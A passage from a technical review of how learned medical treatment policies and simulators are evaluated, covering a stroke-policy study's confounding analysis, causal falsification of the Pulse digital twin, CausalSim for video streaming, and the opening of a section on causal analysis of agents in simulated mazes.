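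The review concludes that the result needs prospective validation, and supports a real-world evaluation in which a human checks each decision for danger. A first stage could run the policy on new patients without showing clinicians its recommendations, which would reveal hazardous recommendations and missing data at no risk to anyone. Measuring how the advice affects survival would require a randomised trial, which is practical because deaths from sepsis, unlike serious crashes, are common enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 22% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 6,500 patients in each group.

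## A stroke treatment policy whose apparent benefit disappeared

Some of the sepsis evaluations gave implausible results, such as a policy under which almost nobody died. A flawed evaluation can also produce a small, plausible and statistically significant benefit. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, published in August 2026 by Kihun Rhee of the South Korean medical AI company JLK, tests one such benefit under several definitions of the reward, and by the last it is no longer distinguishable from zero.

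### Six treatments and two decisions

An ischaemic stroke occurs when a clot cuts off blood to part of the brain. Doctors then prescribe drugs to prevent another clot. These include antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, and anticoagulants, both of which can cause bleeding. Many patients also receive a statin to lower cholesterol. Guidelines leave some choices open, such as when to start an anticoagulant after a large stroke, which carries a risk of early bleeding into the brain.

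Rhee started from a registry of 129,033 admissions to 20 large South Korean hospitals. The main analysis covers 44,894 patients admitted after a change in national guidelines in April 2018, all with a disability score three months later. The policy chooses among six treatments:

| Treatment | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Two antiplatelet drugs | 58.9% |
| Anticoagulant and statin | 16.2% |
| Antiplatelet drug and statin | 15.1% |
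| None of these drugs | 5.6% |
| Anticoagulant alone | 2.5% |
| One antiplatelet drug alone | 1.7% |

The policy selects treatment twice, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. Of the 421 variables that describe a patient, 414 barely change between the two decisions. Six of the other seven record the treatment itself, and the seventh, a stroke-severity score after 24 hours, is missing for about 80% of patients. The problem is therefore close to a single decision, so reinforcement learning offers little advantage over simpler causal methods.

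The reward is based on the modified Rankin Scale (mRS), which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death):

final reward = −mRS/6 − 0.3 (if the patient died) + 0.1 (if mRS is 0 or 1)

Each step on the scale therefore changes the reward by about 0.167. A further reward after the first decision depends on the change in the severity score over 24 hours and is zero if the score is missing.

### From +0.0101 to +0.0025

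Rhee used fitted Q-evaluation, the model-based method described for sepsis, to compare the value of the learned policy with that of the doctors' treatment. Rhee could not use importance sampling because it left an effective sample of only 94 patients.

With the standard reward, the policy's improvement over doctors was +0.0069 (p = 0.048). If we ignore the extra terms for death and good recovery, this equals about four patients in a hundred ending one step lower on the scale. Rhee then added a penalty of 0.2 for early deterioration, a worsening of at least four points on the severity score within 72 hours. The improvement rose to +0.0101 (p = 0.0002), or about six patients in a hundred.

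The p-values come from 15 estimates, made with five divisions of the data and three random starting points. These estimates share training data, so they are not independent. In a stricter test that uses only the three averages, +0.0101 is still significant but +0.0069 is not.

The next step was to remove prognosis from the reward. Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's mRS from 743 baseline variables, none of them a treatment. It explained 70% of the variation in outcomes. The new final reward is

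−(mRS − predicted mRS)/6

so a patient who was expected to reach 4 but reached 3 now earns +0.167, where the old reward was −0.5. Rhee adjusted the deterioration penalty in the same way, by subtracting each patient's predicted risk of deterioration. With both adjustments the improvement was +0.0025 (p = 0.291).

Differences in prognosis can make a treatment policy look beneficial when it has no effect. Suppose that 100 patients have mild strokes and will end at 1 on the scale, 100 have severe strokes and will end at 4, and neither of two drugs makes any difference. Doctors give drug A to 80 of the mild patients and 20 of the severe ones, and drug B to everyone else. The average outcome is 1.6 with A and 3.4 with B. If an evaluation doesn't account for stroke severity, giving everyone A will appear to improve the average from 2.5 to 1.6. Subtracting each patient's predicted outcome from the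 actual outcome gives zero for every patient, which removes the apparent benefit.

Rhee calls this "reward-embedded confounding" and considers it distinct from confounding in the choice of treatment. I doubt the two can be separated. In the example, comparing mild patients only with mild patients and severe only with severe would show no benefit even with the raw score. More generally, a prediction made from a patient's condition at admission does not depend on the treatment that follows, so subtracting it should change the values of the learned policy and the doctors' treatment by the same amount, leaving the difference between them unchanged. If the estimated difference changes, the most likely explanation is that the evaluation had not fully adjusted for prognosis, perhaps because the prediction used 743 variables and the policy's description of a patient used only 421.

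On this reading, removing prognosis from the reward is a useful test for failed adjustment, but Rhee's version changes other things as well. The new final reward also drops the extra terms for death and good recovery, and Rhee appears to have trained a new policy for each reward. The figures of +0.0101 and +0.0025 may therefore describe different policies scored with different rewards. A better test would hold one policy fixed and subtract a prediction of the whole reward.

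### The two-by-two experiment

To locate the bias, Rhee ran a factorial experiment, which changes two things separately and together. The estimated improvements were:

| Final reward | Without deterioration penalty | With deterioration penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Raw disability score | +0.0069 | +0.0101 |
| Predicted prognosis removed | +0.0033 | −0.0065 |

Removing prognosis from the final reward lowers the estimate by 0.0036 without the penalty and by 0.0166 with it, an average of 0.0101 (p = 0.001). The smaller reduction could easily be chance, judging by the intervals of the two estimates, but the difference between the two reductions is significant (p = 0.004). Rhee's explanation is that severe strokes lead to both early deterioration and lasting disability, so the penalty amplifies the bias in the final reward.

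The paper describes the second factor as a raw or an adjusted penalty, but the average and gap it reports match the table above, where the penalty is either absent or present. It reports no result for a raw final reward with an adjusted penalty, so we can't tell how much bias the penalty would have by itself.

The paper's headline figure of 218.6% comes from comparing two changes. Adjusting both parts of the reward lowers the estimate from +0.0101 to +0.0025, a net fall of 0.0076. Adjusting only the final reward lowers it to −0.0065, a fall of 0.0167, which is 218.6% of the net fall. Adjusting the penalty as well then raises the estimate by 0.0090. The percentage is so high because the second change partly cancels the first, and it should not be read as the share of the benefit that was due to bias. (The paper gives p = 0.279 for the rise of 0.0090, which is hard to reconcile with the narrow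 intervals around the two estimates.)

The figure of −0.0065 (95% interval −0.0111 to −0.0019) matters more than the percentage because an analyst who had adjusted only the final reward would have reported that the policy was significantly worse than doctors. The four cells and the fully adjusted estimate range from significant benefit to significant harm, even though they use largely the same patients.

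### An E-value of 18.37

Before removing prognosis, Rhee ran a sensitivity analysis for hidden confounding. *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) introduced the E-value for this purpose. The E-value is the smallest factor by which an unmeasured confounder would have to be associated with both the treatment and the outcome, after accounting for the measured variables, to explain a result away.

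It follows from a limit on how much bias a confounder can cause. If the confounder raises the risk of the outcome by a factor of at most R₁, and is at most R₂ times as common in one treatment group as in the other, it can inflate a risk ratio by no more than

B = R₁R₂ / (R₁ + R₂ − 1)

Setting R₁ and R₂ both equal to E, and B equal to the observed risk ratio RR, gives E²/(2E − 1) = RR. The solution is

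E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio below 1, the analyst first takes its inverse. In VanderWeele and Ding's example, formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infection as breastfed ones, so E is about 7.3. To explain away the difference, a confounder such as the mother's smoking would need to be that strongly associated with both feeding and death. The lower end of the confidence interval, 1.8, has an E-value of 3.0. The factor of 1.46 reported for the vasopressin policy in sepsis is the same kind of number.

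A policy improvement is not a risk ratio, so Rhee had to convert it, and used

RR = exp(improvement / standard error)

For the improvement of +0.0101, the fraction is about 2.2, which gives an RR of about 9.4 and an E of 18.37. Hardly any confounder in medicine is that strong, so confounding seems unlikely to explain the benefit.

But an estimate divided by its standard error measures how precisely the analyst knows the effect, not how large it is. Rhee's sensitivity analysis therefore gives the same improvement an E-value of 18, 36 or 302, depending on whether one counts 3, 5 or 15 of the repeated estimates as independent. VanderWeele and Ding state that a larger sample cannot make an estimate's E-value arbitrarily large, because the E-value depends on the size of the association.

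For continuous outcomes they suggest RR ≈ exp(0.91 × d), where d is the difference divided by the outcome's standard deviation. The mRS in Rhee's patients has a standard deviation of 1.7 steps, or 0.28 on the scale of the reward. That makes d about 0.036, RR about 1.03 and E about 1.2. Under the standard reward, the policy disagreed with doctors on three or four patients in ten at each decision. If the whole benefit came from a group of that size, E would be only 1.4 or 1.5. The conversion is rough for a policy with six treatments, but these values of E are all far below 18.

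Rhee concedes that the mapping is non-standard and probably too high, and argues that this strengthens the paper's conclusion because the benefit would be even less robust. That is true of the benefit, but it undermines the paper's other lesson, that the result was biased even though it passed a test for hidden confounding. With the usual conversion, the result would have failed that test.

*Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value* (VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur, 2019) gives a better reason not to rely on a large E-value. An E-value concerns only the confounding left after adjustment for measured variables, and a large one is strong evidence only if those variables plausibly control much of the confounding. If the evaluation had not adjusted for recorded severity, even a correctly calculated E-value of 18 would have been no protection.

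### Checks by other methods

Rhee reports that several other analyses point the same way. They are less independent than they sound.

One analysis repeats the comparison using disability after one year, for 35,744 patients. The improvement falls from +0.0133 (p = 0.001) to −0.0004 (p = 0.843) when prognosis is removed. So the pattern isn't limited to the three-month score, but the patients come from the same registry and nearly all were in the first analysis.

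Another check uses a T-learner, which fits one outcome model to treated patients and one to untreated patients and subtracts the predictions. The treatment is a statin, which 90.2% of patients received. The estimated benefit falls from 0.0355 to 0.0088 when prognosis is removed, and to 0.0029 among the 9,900 patients whose chance of a statin was between 10% and 90%. Both remaining benefits are statistically significant, so they do not confirm a null result. The check also uses the same prognosis-adjusted outcome as the main analysis, so any fault in that outcome would affect both. Tjandra and colleagues call T-learners fragile because an error in either model directly affects the difference. The unadjusted benefit of 0.0355 equals 0.21 steps on the mRS, but an appendix on age and sex gives 0.006 steps for what seems to be the same model and the same patients.

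The third check measures recurrent strokes directly, which these drugs are meant to prevent. Among 32,583 patients, none of the three treatments (statins, two antiplatelet drugs, or anticoagulants) significantly reduced recurrent ischaemic stroke (p = 0.12 to 0.23). This analysis compares whole treatments rather than evaluating the policy, and it is also affected by confounding. Patients with an irregular heartbeat had more recurrent strokes of any kind if they took an anticoagulant. Rhee attributes this to confounding by indication and a comparison group of only 527. If that explanation is right, the null results in the same analysis are no more reliable.

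Rhee also tried hospitals' prescribing rates as an instrumental variable, but discarded the result because hospitals that prescribed more anticoagulants differed in other ways. The most informative evidence may be an earlier screen on a larger set of patients, in which none of five families of learning algorithms showed a significant improvement over doctors.

### A checklist for clinical policies

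From this experience Rhee derives six steps for anyone who evaluates a learned treatment policy from records:

1. Report fitted Q-evaluation, and don't rely on the learning algorithm's own value estimates if they are at least twice as large. In this study they were 5 to 131 times as large.
2. Use importance sampling only if the effective sample size is at least 10% of the actual one.
3. Calculate an E-value for unmeasured confounding.
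4. Remove predicted prognosis from the reward and see whether the benefit survives.
5. Check the result with causal methods that don't involve reinforcement learning.
6. Test whether findings for subgroups are stable.

Rhee applied the checklist to three policies: the AI Clinician, a 2024 sepsis policy by Choi and colleagues, and a 2025 coronary artery disease policy by Ghasemi and colleagues. None of the three papers reported fitted Q-evaluation or any of the last three steps. These omissions don't show that the policies are bad, and nobody has yet tested whether the checklist separates good policies from bad ones.

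Steps 1, 2 and 4 seem worth adopting now, since they take little extra work and can expose a serious error. Step 3 needs the standard conversion. The null analysis that Tjandra and colleagues recommend would be a useful seventh step. The analyst invents a treatment with no effect and checks that the method finds none. To test a policy this way, the analyst could replace the real outcomes with simulated ones that depend only on prognosis, then repeat the training and evaluation. Any apparent improvement would be bias, and the analyst would know its size.

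### How much the null result rules out

Removing prognosis can also remove some of a treatment's real effect. If nearly every patient with a condition receives a drug, the model's prediction for those patients already includes the drug's benefit. Rhee estimates that no more than 27% of the effect is lost this way. Correcting for a loss of 27% would raise the estimate in which only the final reward is adjusted from +0.0033 to about +0.0045. The bound comes from statins alone and assumes that they help everyone equally, which fits poorly with a policy meant to treat different patients differently.

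Rhee tested the method on simulated outcomes with known effects and recovered about three quarters of each effect. When the true effect was zero, Rhee still estimated a change of −0.026 mRS steps. Because a lower mRS is better, this bias seems to favour treatment, although Rhee describes it as making a benefit harder to find. The bias is also larger than the policy's final estimate, which is equivalent to 0.015 steps.

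Whether a difference of 0.015 steps matters depends on what counts as the smallest important difference. Rhee uses one full step and concludes that the policy achieves about 1.5% of it. The review *Minimal Clinically Important Difference of Scales Reported in Stroke Trials* also uses one full step. Both cite *Minimal Clinically Important Difference for Safe and Simple Novel Acute Ischemic Stroke Therapies*, in which Cranston, Kaplan and Saver (2017) instead asked 122 stroke neurologists how many more patients in a hundred would have to be independent after three months for a safe new treatment to be worthwhile. The median answer was 1.3.

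One step is a reasonable threshold for a single patient, but the policy's estimate is an average over thousands. The upper end of its interval, +0.0075, equals 4.5 patients in a hundred improving by one step. Not all of them would become independent, but enough might to satisfy the neurologists. Goyal, McDonough and colleagues (2022) note in *The Challenge of Designing Stroke Trials That Change Practice* that there is no universal threshold, because it depends on the treatment and its risks. Rhee accepts in the appendix that effects too small for the study to detect could matter across a whole population.

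The policy also had little room to improve care, because these hospitals follow guidelines closely and more than 80% of patients with an irregular heartbeat already received an anticoagulant. The policy might achieve more where practice varies more, but it might also do more harm. Of its recommendations, 6% broke guideline rules and had to be blocked, and the data lacked the repeated blood tests needed to monitor bleeding risk.

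Rhee is the paper's only author and works for a company that sells medical AI. Commercial bias is a smaller worry here, because a finding that a treatment policy has no demonstrable benefit doesn't look like marketing, than the fact that outsiders can't easily check 33 experiments by one person. Privacy rules keep the patient records closed, and the planned code release will include only synthetic examples. Researchers with access to another stroke registry could repeat the two-by-two experiment, preferably with one fixed policy and the missing combination included.

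## A simulator of the human body checked against intensive care records

If developers had a simulated patient that responded to drugs as real patients do, they could try out a treatment policy for sepsis or stroke at no risk to anyone. The hard part is showing that it does respond that way. Hospital records are the obvious evidence, but they contain the same confounding that made the evaluations of those policies unreliable. Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, work out what such records can establish about a simulator. They tried their method on the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulation of the human body for medical training and research. (A preprint appeared in 2023, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the final version in 2026.)

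### What a correct twin has to predict

A digital twin is a simulation meant to predict how a particular real process will respond to interventions. Its inputs are a starting state x₀, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and a sequence of actions a, such as a dose for each of the next four hours. Its output is a simulated future. Many twins include some randomness, so repeated runs give a range of futures. Cornish and colleagues call a twin interventionally correct if, for every sequence of actions and almost every starting state,

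P(simulated future | x₀, a) = P(real future | x₀, do(a))

If 30% of patients in a certain state would die under a treatment, 30% of a correct twin's runs from that state end in death. The twin need not predict what will happen to any particular patient. Matching such rates is enough to choose a treatment policy, even one that changes the dose after each new measurement.

A correct twin can still mislead a doctor who starts using it partway through treatment. Suppose a patient has had a high dose for three hours although the recorded measurements look mild. The earlier doctor probably noticed something that isn't in the record, so this patient is likely to be sicker than others with the same measurements, but the twin's prediction is an average over all patients with those measurements. For this use, Cornish and colleagues suggest that developers treat the patient's whole history so far as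 the starting state and test the twin's predictions from there.

Developers usually check a twin by comparing its output with published values or recorded outcomes. Cornish and colleagues use a twin of a car to show how this check can mislead. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but makes one with old pads skid. Drivers know how old their pads are and avoid braking hard on old ones, but the records don't include the age of the pads. Nearly all the hard braking in the data therefore comes from cars with new pads, which stop without skidding. A twin that correctly represents the whole fleet will look too pessimistic against these records, while one that treats every car as if its pads were new will match them closely.

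### Why records can refute a twin but not certify it

Cornish and colleagues use a standard result of causal inference to prove that even a much larger set of records couldn't settle whether the twin is correct. For any sequence of actions that some patients did not receive, we can imagine a second world that differs from the real one only in how those patients would have responded to that sequence. Nobody observed those responses, so both worlds produce exactly the same records, however many patients there are. The twin can be correct in at most one of the two worlds, and nobody can tell from the records which one is real.

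Certification becomes possible with further assumptions, most commonly that there is no unmeasured confounding. A randomised trial guarantees this by design. It also holds if the recorded state and the action completely determine what happens next, which may be reasonable for some simple physical systems but not for a patient. *Equilibrium Causal Digital Twins* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) shows that even experiments have limits, by constructing pairs of systems with feedback that agree under every experiment in a finite design but disagree on the counterfactual of interest. Inferring the result of a new experiment from those already run therefore requires some assumption about the system's structure.

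Refuting a twin takes much less than showing that it is correct. If the data show that a twin violates a condition any correct twin would satisfy, the twin is wrong. Cornish and colleagues borrow this strategy from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that science advances by refuting theories. They need a condition that can be tested against the records however severe the confounding is.

### Bounds for a single decision

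The economist Charles Manski published such a condition in 1990. The derivation, as *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) presents it, starts by splitting the population into people who received the treatment and people who didn't. Let X = 1 mean that a patient received it, and let Y(1) be 1 if the patient would survive with it and 0 otherwise. Then

P(Y(1) = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X = 1) P(X = 1) + P(Y(1) = 1 | X = 0) P(X = 0)

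The left-hand side is the survival rate if everyone were treated. The records supply everything on the right except P(Y(1) = 1 | X = 0), the share of untreated patients who would have survived with the treatment. That share must lie between 0 and 1, so substituting these values gives the lower and upper bounds on the survival rate.

Suppose that 60% of patients get a treatment and 80% of those survive. If everyone got it, the survival rate would be at least 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, and at most 48% + 40% = 88%.

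A twin that predicts 95% survival must be wrong, because 117.5% of the untreated patients would have to survive if treated. A twin that predicts 60% could be right. It would require 30% of the untreated patients to survive with the treatment, which is possible if doctors withheld it from the sickest. A twin that predicts 80% matches the survival rate of the treated patients in the records, but it is correct only if the untreated patients would have survived at the same rate with the treatment. Both the 60% and 80% predictions fall within the bounds, so the bounds give no reason to prefer either.

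The range is 40 percentage points wide, equal to the share of patients who did not get the treatment. For an outcome on another scale, the width is that share multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest possible values. Data from more patients would make the estimates of the two bounds more precise but would not bring the bounds closer together.

Such ranges are often too wide to be useful. In 1953 the statistician William Cochran tried the idea on surveys with missing answers and gave it up for this reason, according to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). The range is even wider for the effect of a treatment, which is the difference between two uncertain quantities. If half of the untreated patients in the example survive, the survival rate if nobody were treated is between 20% and 80%. The effect of treating everyone is then between −32 and +68 percentage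 points. For a yes-or-no outcome this range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so the bounds alone can't show whether a treatment helps. They are more useful for testing a twin, because a twin predicts a specific number and even a wide range excludes some numbers.

An analyst can narrow the range by adding assumptions. If the treatment never harms anyone, the half of the untreated patients who survived would also have survived with treatment. This raises the lower bound from 48% to 68%, so the twin that predicts 60% is now wrong too. Few doctors would accept this assumption for vasopressors, however. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of this field, recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each narrows the bounds. That would suit a safety case because reviewers could see which refutations depend on an assumption they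 doubt.

### Bounds for a sequence of decisions

As in the sepsis evaluations, few patients receive any given sequence of doses. If 60% of patients get the specified dose at each of four steps, regardless of what they got before, only 13% get all four. Manski's range then covers 87% of the possible values.

It helps to ask about a narrower group in which the sequence is more common. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026) does this by calculating Manski's bounds for patients with the same recorded characteristics. With a sequence, though, the most useful characteristics may appear only after treatment has begun, such as blood pressure an hour after the first dose. Manski's bounds can't use these, because nobody knows what that blood pressure would have been in patients who didn't get the first dose. Cornish and colleagues derive new bounds that can use these later characteristics.

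A hypothetical example has 1,000 patients and a plan to give fluid in the first hour and a vasopressor in the second. In the records, 900 patients get the fluid. An hour later, 200 of them still have low blood pressure, and 180 of those get the vasopressor. Only ten of the other 700 get it. In total, 190 of the 1,000 patients received both treatments, so Manski's range for all patients is 81 percentage points wide.

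An analyst can also bound the survival rate for only the patients who would still have low blood pressure after the fluid. Of the 180 who had low pressure and got both treatments, say 135 survived. Another 20 had low pressure but got no vasopressor. An unknown number of the 100 patients who never got fluid would also have belonged to this group, but Cornish and colleagues prove that the analyst can safely include them all. The survival rate under the plan is then at least 135/300 = 45%, and at most (135 + 120)/300 = 85%. If only some of the 100 belonged to the group, the correct range would lie inside this one.

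The new range is 40 points wide, about half of Manski's, because doctors nearly always gave a vasopressor in this situation. In general, let N be the number of steps for which a patient's actual treatment followed the plan before it first departed from it. The analyst includes every patient whose measurements fit the definition of the group up to step N. Patients who followed the whole plan count with their actual outcome. Everyone else counts with the lowest possible value y_min for the lower bound and the highest, y_max, for the upper bound. The width is

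upper − lower = (y_max − y_min) × [1 − P(followed the whole plan | included)]

These bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions, since for each bound, the true value equals the bound in some possible world that fits the records. The group must also cover a range of values, such as all blood pressures below the median. Cornish and colleagues show that useful bounds at one exact value of a continuous measurement are impossible in general.

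The test is weak for a long sequence of unusual doses, because the formula then gives a range that excludes almost nothing, unless the analyst can find a group of patients who commonly receive that sequence.

### Testing Pulse

The developers of Pulse had checked it against values from the medical literature and expert opinion. Cornish and colleagues compared it with the records of 11,677 sepsis patients over their first four hours of intensive care. The records came from MIMIC-III, the database used to develop the AI Clinician. They used the same 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses as the AI Clinician's developers, but with hourly steps.

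The researchers set aside 5% of the patients (583) for choosing what to test, so that the choice would not bias the results, and used the other 11,094 for the tests. They defined groups by sex, age and whether the quantity of interest was above or below its median at each hour. Each combination of a quantity, a group and a treatment sequence gave two hypotheses, that Pulse's average is not below the lower bound and that it is not above the upper one. The 721 combinations gave 1,442 hypotheses. They then ran Pulse 26,115 times, starting each run from a real patient's data.

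With finite data, both the bounds and Pulse's average are uncertain. A hypothesis is rejected only if the confidence interval for Pulse's average lies entirely beyond the interval for the bound. The researchers calculated these intervals with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any outcome with a limited range and any number of patients, but gives wide intervals. They also used the Holm–Bonferroni method to correct for the number of tests. Without a correction, a perfect twin could fail as many as 72 of the 1,442 tests by chance, on average. The method limits the chance of even one false rejection to 5%, and requires the strongest result to have a p-value below 0.05/1,442, or about 0.00003. At that level, the margin of error for a group of 100 real patients is 23% of the outcome's range.

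Even so, Pulse failed 85 tests:

| Quantity | Rejected | Tested | Can a run start from the patient's own value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloride in blood | 24 | 94 | No |
| Sodium in blood | 21 | 94 | No |
| Potassium in blood | 13 | 94 | No |
| Skin temperature | 10 | 86 | No |
| Calcium in blood | 5 | 88 | No |
| Glucose in blood | 5 | 96 | No |
| Carbon dioxide pressure | 3 | 70 | No |
| Bicarbonate in blood | 2 | 90 | No |
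| Systolic blood pressure | 2 | 154 | Yes |
| Oxygen pressure, mean blood pressure | 0 | 170 | No |
| Heart rate, respiration rate, diastolic blood pressure | 0 | 406 | Yes |

(The paper's text mentions ten quantities with rejections, but its tables list nine. Its full table also has 80 hypotheses about the acidity of the blood, with no rejections, which are not part of the 1,442.)

Manski's original bounds led to 22 rejections among 690 hypotheses, compared with 85 under the new bounds, so the new bounds made the test considerably stronger. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with bootstrapping, a less cautious method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, raised the number of rejections under the new bounds to 281.

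The errors for each quantity were also consistent in direction. Pulse's averages were too low for chloride and skin temperature and too high for sodium and glucose. There was little evidence of errors in both directions for any quantity.

Many of the rejections may simply reflect wrong starting values, as the last column of the table suggests. The version of Pulse in the study accepts only seven facts about a patient: age, sex, weight, heart rate, respiration rate, and systolic and diastolic blood pressure. It sets everything else to a default value, and 83 of the 85 rejections concern quantities that start at a default. These defaults may be wrong for patients with sepsis, who often have abnormal blood chemistry. Wrong starting values would also explain why the errors for each quantity go in one direction.

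These are still failures under the definition of correctness, and anyone who relied on Pulse for such a patient's sodium level would be misled. But a developer can't tell from the rejections whether to let users enter laboratory results or to change how the simulated body responds to fluids. The method can test any outcome an analyst can calculate from the measurements. For example, testing the change in sodium between the first hour and the fourth would reduce the influence of the starting value.

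Other choices in the set-up could have contributed to the rejections. Each simulated patient received the median dose for its dose level, while real patients received a range of doses, and the highest level has no upper limit. The simulated patients also ate and drank every three hours, which many patients with sepsis can't do. A rejection therefore applies to Pulse as the researchers ran it on these patients.

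### What passing the test is worth

Pulse failed none of the 162 heart rate tests, but this is not good evidence that it predicts heart rate correctly, because some of the ranges were probably too wide to exclude a wrong answer. The tests are weakest for the treatments whose risks most need study. By the paper's dose counts, doctors gave no vasopressor in 86% of patient-hours, and gave the highest level of both fluid and vasopressor in only 1.6%. This is the positivity problem again, although here the shortage of data makes the tests inconclusive rather than wrong.

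The test also ignores extreme values. The bounds require a lowest and a highest possible outcome, and a measurement like glucose has no obvious limits. Cornish and colleagues therefore limited each quantity to the range between the 20th and 80th percentiles of comparable patients in the 5% they had set aside. Any value above the 80th percentile counts as equal to it, so a dangerously high glucose level counts the same as a moderately high one. Pulse could predict too few dangerous values and still pass. A yes-or-no outcome, such as whether glucose falls below 70 mg/dL, would be better for a safety claim, because the outcome is then 0 or 1 and nothing has to be cut off.

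Cornish and colleagues point out that the results may also be misleading if patients where the twin is used respond differently from those in the data. The data come from a single hospital and leave out patients with gaps in their hourly vital signs.

### When the closer match is the wrong one

Cornish and colleagues also compared Pulse with the records directly, as a conventional validation would. For two combinations of patient group and treatment sequence, they plotted Pulse's average bicarbonate level beside the average among patients who had received that sequence. The causal test rejected Pulse for the combination in which the two averages were closer, where Pulse's average after one hour was above the upper bound. It did not reject Pulse for the other combination.

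The width of the bounds explains how this can happen. Suppose that bicarbonate can range from 20 to 30 units, and that the patients who received the treatment average 24 in both groups. The other figures are also invented:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who received the treatment | 90% | 30% |
| Bounds on the average if all received it | 23.6 to 24.6 | 21.2 to 28.2 |
| Twin's prediction | 25 | 27 |
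| Difference from the records | 1 | 3 |
| Result | Rejected | Not rejected |

In group A, so few patients went without the treatment that even the most extreme outcomes for them could not raise the average to 25. In group B, most patients went without it, and if they would have responded differently from those who received it, the true average could well be 27.

The twin's prediction may be further off for group B than for group A, and the records can't show whether it is. The average among patients who received the treatment always lies within the bounds, so a twin that fails the causal test must also differ from the records, and a direct comparison would show that difference. The bounds also show which of these differences confounding can't explain, so that developers don't "correct" a twin to match confounded records, as they might with the car that skids on old brake pads.

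The results for glucose were similar. For two groups, the distributions of simulated and recorded values looked almost the same, but Pulse failed the test in only one.

### CausalSim: correcting a simulator with a randomised trial

There is no record of what the 11,677 patients' blood chemistry would have been under other doses. Video streaming is not safety-critical, but it is a useful contrast because a streaming service can easily randomise and then check a simulator's predictions against measured results. Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022) made this check in *CausalSim*, using data from Puffer, a public video service for research that randomly assigns each viewing session to an algorithm.

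The algorithm divides a video into short pieces and chooses the picture quality of each one. Higher quality means larger files, and if they arrive too slowly, the video stalls. To test a new algorithm, engineers usually replay download speeds recorded in old sessions while the new algorithm makes the choices. They assume that the speeds would have been the same under the new algorithm. But a connection takes time to reach full speed, so an algorithm that requests small files tends to record lower speeds on the same network. The recorded speeds therefore depend partly on the old algorithm's choices, and replaying them builds the effects of those choices into the simulation.

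The speed m depends on the algorithm's choice a and on hidden network conditions u, such as the capacity of the slowest link. In the simplest version of the model, m = c_a × u, where c_a is a constant for each choice. Suppose one algorithm always requests small files and averages 4 megabits per second, while another always requests large files and averages 5. Because sessions were assigned to the algorithms at random, network conditions are the same on average for both, so the constant for large files is 5/4 of the constant for small ones. This ratio can be calculated without measuring the constants or the network conditions, and it implies that a session that ran at 3.2 megabits per second with small files would have run at 4 with large ones.

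Real algorithms vary their choices and the relation is more complicated, so CausalSim uses three neural networks. The first estimates the hidden conditions from the recorded speed and the choice. The second predicts from this estimate which algorithm was in use. Because the algorithms were assigned at random, the true conditions carry no information about which one was used, so training adjusts the estimate until the second network's predictions are no better than chance. The third network predicts what happens next from the estimated conditions and the new algorithm's choice. Alomar and colleagues prove that the simple version works under certain assumptions, including that the trial has enough algorithms and that they differ enough, but the proof does not cover the version with neural networks.

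The data covered more than 230,000 sessions and five algorithms. Alomar and colleagues left out all the sessions of one algorithm, trained CausalSim on the other four, and predicted how often the missing algorithm's videos would stall. They repeated this for three of the algorithms:

| Simulator | Error in predicted stalling |
|---|---|
| CausalSim | 2% to 28% |
| Replay of recorded speeds | 49% to 68% |
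| Ordinary machine learning | 29% to 187% |

CausalSim ranked two algorithms with similar performance in the wrong order, so it isn't precise enough for close comparisons. Ordinary machine learning predicted how much video was in the player's buffer slightly better than CausalSim in about 30% of cases. In those cases, the old and new algorithms made similar choices, so there was little bias to correct.

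Alomar and colleagues then used CausalSim to look for better settings for BOLA1, one of the older algorithms, and evaluated more than 150 variants in two days. CausalSim predicted that a rival algorithm, BBA, would stall 58% more than the variant they chose. The replay simulator predicted that the variant would stall 34% more than BBA. When Puffer ran both algorithms on real viewers, BBA stalled 43% more, so the replay simulator had the direction wrong. The agreement between 58% and 43% is only a rough check on CausalSim, because the viewers and networks had changed since the original trial.

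These checks concern averages and distributions over many sessions. They don't show that CausalSim correctly predicts what would have happened in a given session, since no session ran twice under the same conditions. Alomar and colleagues could check predictions for individual sessions only in an artificial environment, where the error was about 5% for CausalSim and about 10% for the other two simulators.

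CausalSim assumes that the algorithm's choices do not affect the hidden conditions. This is plausible for streaming, because one viewer's picture quality hardly changes the capacity of a network link. Alomar and colleagues give examples where the assumption fails, such as a change in how a network routes traffic, which would send the video over different links. It would also fail for a patient with sepsis if the hidden condition were the severity of the illness, because treatment is meant to change that.

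In medicine, researchers could avoid this assumption by testing a simulator on a trial arm that its developers have not used. With data from a randomised trial of fluids in sepsis, they could start Pulse from the baseline data of the patients in each arm, treat the simulated patients by that arm's protocol, and compare the average simulated and real outcomes. The result would apply only to those protocols and to patients like those in the trial. But a mismatch too large to be due to chance would count against the simulator without the need for worst-case bounds, and a close match would be evidence in its favour.

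## Simulated agents and robots: finding which input or component caused a failure

Unlike a simulated patient, a simulated maze doesn't have to match anything real to be useful, so an experimenter can change one thing in it, run it again and learn exactly how the software inside responds. Researchers have used such mazes to find out which cue a trained agent follows, and a similar toy problem to find out which part of a controller's behaviour made it fail. These questions are harder to answer for a physical robot, because no two runs start from exactly the same conditions.

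### Two agents that behave alike

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) describes six small experiments at the AI company DeepMind. The agents are programs that learned by trial and error to collect rewards. In one experiment, the agent walks up a T-shaped maze and turns left or right to reach a pill. The floor is sand if the pill is on the left and grass if it is on the right. An agent that always finds the pill may be following the pill or the floor. Recordings can't show which, because positivity fails when no recorded maze has a sandy floor and a pill on the right.

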